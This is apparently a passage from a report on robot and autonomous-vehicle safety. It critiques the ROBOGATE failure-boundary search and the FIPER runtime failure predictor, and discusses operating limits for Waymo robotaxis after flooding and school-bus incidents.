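The adaptive search looks for the most dangerous situations. Another approach maps the boundary between conditions in which a robot usually succeeds and those in which it usually fails. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms that pick up and put down objects. Kim works for the company behind the system.

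The conditions have eight dimensions, including the object's mass, size and friction, the error in the robot's joint positions and the number of obstacles. For a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, the first stage spread 10,000 trials evenly over the range of each dimension. The system then divided each continuous range into ten bins and kept the part where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. A second stage ran 10,000 more trials with each of those dimensions limited to the part kept. Both stages and another 10,000 trials on a second robot took less than 14 hours on one graphics processor.

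Kim used the results to train a statistical model that predicts failure from the conditions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, was 0.754 after the first stage and 0.780 after both. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The later model's result is weak evidence for the second stage, because that model also had twice as much data. Kim compares it with 20,000 evenly spread trials, but reports the same AUC for these as for the first 10,000 (0.754) and doesn't describe a separate experiment. The second stage also placed only 31% of its trials in the boundary region, fewer than the roughly 40% Kim expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

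The most practical result is a formula for the friction μ at which the Franka arm succeeds half of the time with an object of mass *m* in kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

The formula gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object. The discrepancy could matter to a factory that used the formula to decide which objects the arm may handle. Kim also proposes a general minimum friction of 0.49, but the success rate at that friction is only 50%, far below the 92% that ROBOGATE requires before deployment.

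The search could also miss a failure that depends on two conditions together. If the arm drops only objects that are both heavy and slippery, its success rate may look high in every mass bin and every friction bin, much as a large group can hide a rare hazard. A reliable robot might have no bin with a success rate below 70%, and ROBOGATE then uses ranges that its designers chose in advance. Kim has not yet checked the boundaries on a physical arm.

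ROBOGATE also reports a learned policy failing in conditions unlike its training data. Kim trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a policy that turns images and instructions into actions, on demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator. The trained policy succeeded in 97.65% of trials there but in none of 68 trials in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Six other vision-language-action models, including the version of GR00T without this training, also failed every Isaac Sim trial, while a scripted controller succeeded in all of them.

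The two simulators differ in their images, physics, objects and camera views, so the result does not show which difference mattered. Kim argues that the scripted controller's success rules out a fault in the test system, but that controller may not have used the camera images or the step that converts a model's outputs into arm movements. A fault in either could also explain why every model failed even with standard objects and lighting. The result is a good reason to test a policy where it will operate, but it is weaker evidence about how the policy would perform on a real robot.

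### Detecting trouble during operation

No search before deployment will find every dangerous condition, so a robot also needs a way to detect problems while it operates. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, which learns to predict failures from successful runs alone.

FIPER monitors two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. FIPER trains a neural network on observations from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose parameters are random and fixed. The trained network is usually accurate on observations similar to those from the successful runs and inaccurate on others, so a large difference between the two networks' outputs indicates an unfamiliar situation.

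The other signal measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do. FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy for the same observation, sorts the actions into bins and calculates their entropy. Entropy works better than variance because a policy can have several clear options. If half the sampled actions pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is high, but the entropy is low because the actions fall into a few bins. Actions scattered in all directions have a high entropy.

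FIPER adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. A novel object does not trigger an alarm if the policy's uncertainty stays low, and neither does a brief rise in uncertainty in a familiar scene. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

They tested the method on three simulated and two real tasks, such as folding a rope and pushing a chair, and caused failures by changing objects and starting positions. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when FIPER correctly predicted a failure.

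| Alarm rule | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signals | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either signal | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

Both versions that require two signals had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 0.78. For the time-varying version, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. The best of the four earlier methods averaged 0.69.

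Römer and colleagues prove that FIPER limits the probability of a false alarm in a successful run under familiar conditions. The proof covers the two conformal types of threshold but not the time-varying one, which caught more failures. It also doesn't establish how many failures FIPER will miss, because that would require data on failures. A policy that is confidently wrong in a new situation would have low entropy and might trigger no alarm.

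False alarms become a greater problem when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs and FIPER performs as in the first row. In 1,000 runs it would catch about 9 of the 10 failures but raise about 347 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. The rate of false alarms might be lower in ordinary use, since the tests included many altered scenes. A robot that can safely pause for a few seconds could tolerate more false alarms than a car on a freeway could.

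An alarm protects people only if the robot then responds safely. The Waymo car in San Antonio had detected the water, but it needed a rule that made it stop or turn back in time.

### When to restrict where the robot operates

The expected harm from a hazard is the number of encounters multiplied by the probability of failure in each encounter and by the harm each failure causes. Training reduces the probability of failure, whereas an operating limit reduces the number of encounters.

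For example, suppose a fleet encounters 100 flooded roads a year and drives into 10% of them. Limits that prevent 90% of these encounters would reduce the expected number of failures from 10 to 1 a year. To match this without limits, training would have to cut the failure rate from 10% to 1%, and confirming the improvement would take about three years of floods. The limits can take effect the same day and require no training examples of floods.

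Limits work best when people can predict the hazard without relying on the robot's judgement. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on the day of the incident. A rule based on such warnings could have kept the car away. Road agencies also plan many closures in advance, and schools know when their buses load.

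In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating in its area during bus loading hours until the company had fixed its software. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The company cited its overall safety record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That average does not measure the risk around school buses, and stopping for a few hours a day would have left most of the service running.

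Some hazards can't be avoided with such a limit. A burst pipe can flood a road on a dry day, and an officer may start directing traffic at any intersection. Avoiding these would mean suspending the whole service. If Waymo's figure of 91% is right, passengers who switched to human drivers would have serious-injury crashes at about 11 times the rate. A broad suspension could cause more harm than the hazard, although the 91% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving and may not apply to freeways or storms. For unpredictable hazards, developers have to rely more on training, simulation and safe responses to signs of danger.

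A narrow limit can also fail if its boundaries are wrong, as the flooded streets in May suggest. Suspending freeway service is a much broader restriction, but it prevents every encounter with a closed freeway lane while engineers work on the cause. However, the driverless cars gather no new experience on freeways during the suspension. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect data with a person ready to intervene.

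Before lifting a limit, a company needs evidence about the condition that led to it. California's freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The 11 reported closed-lane incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the published accounts omit how many closures the cars handled correctly.
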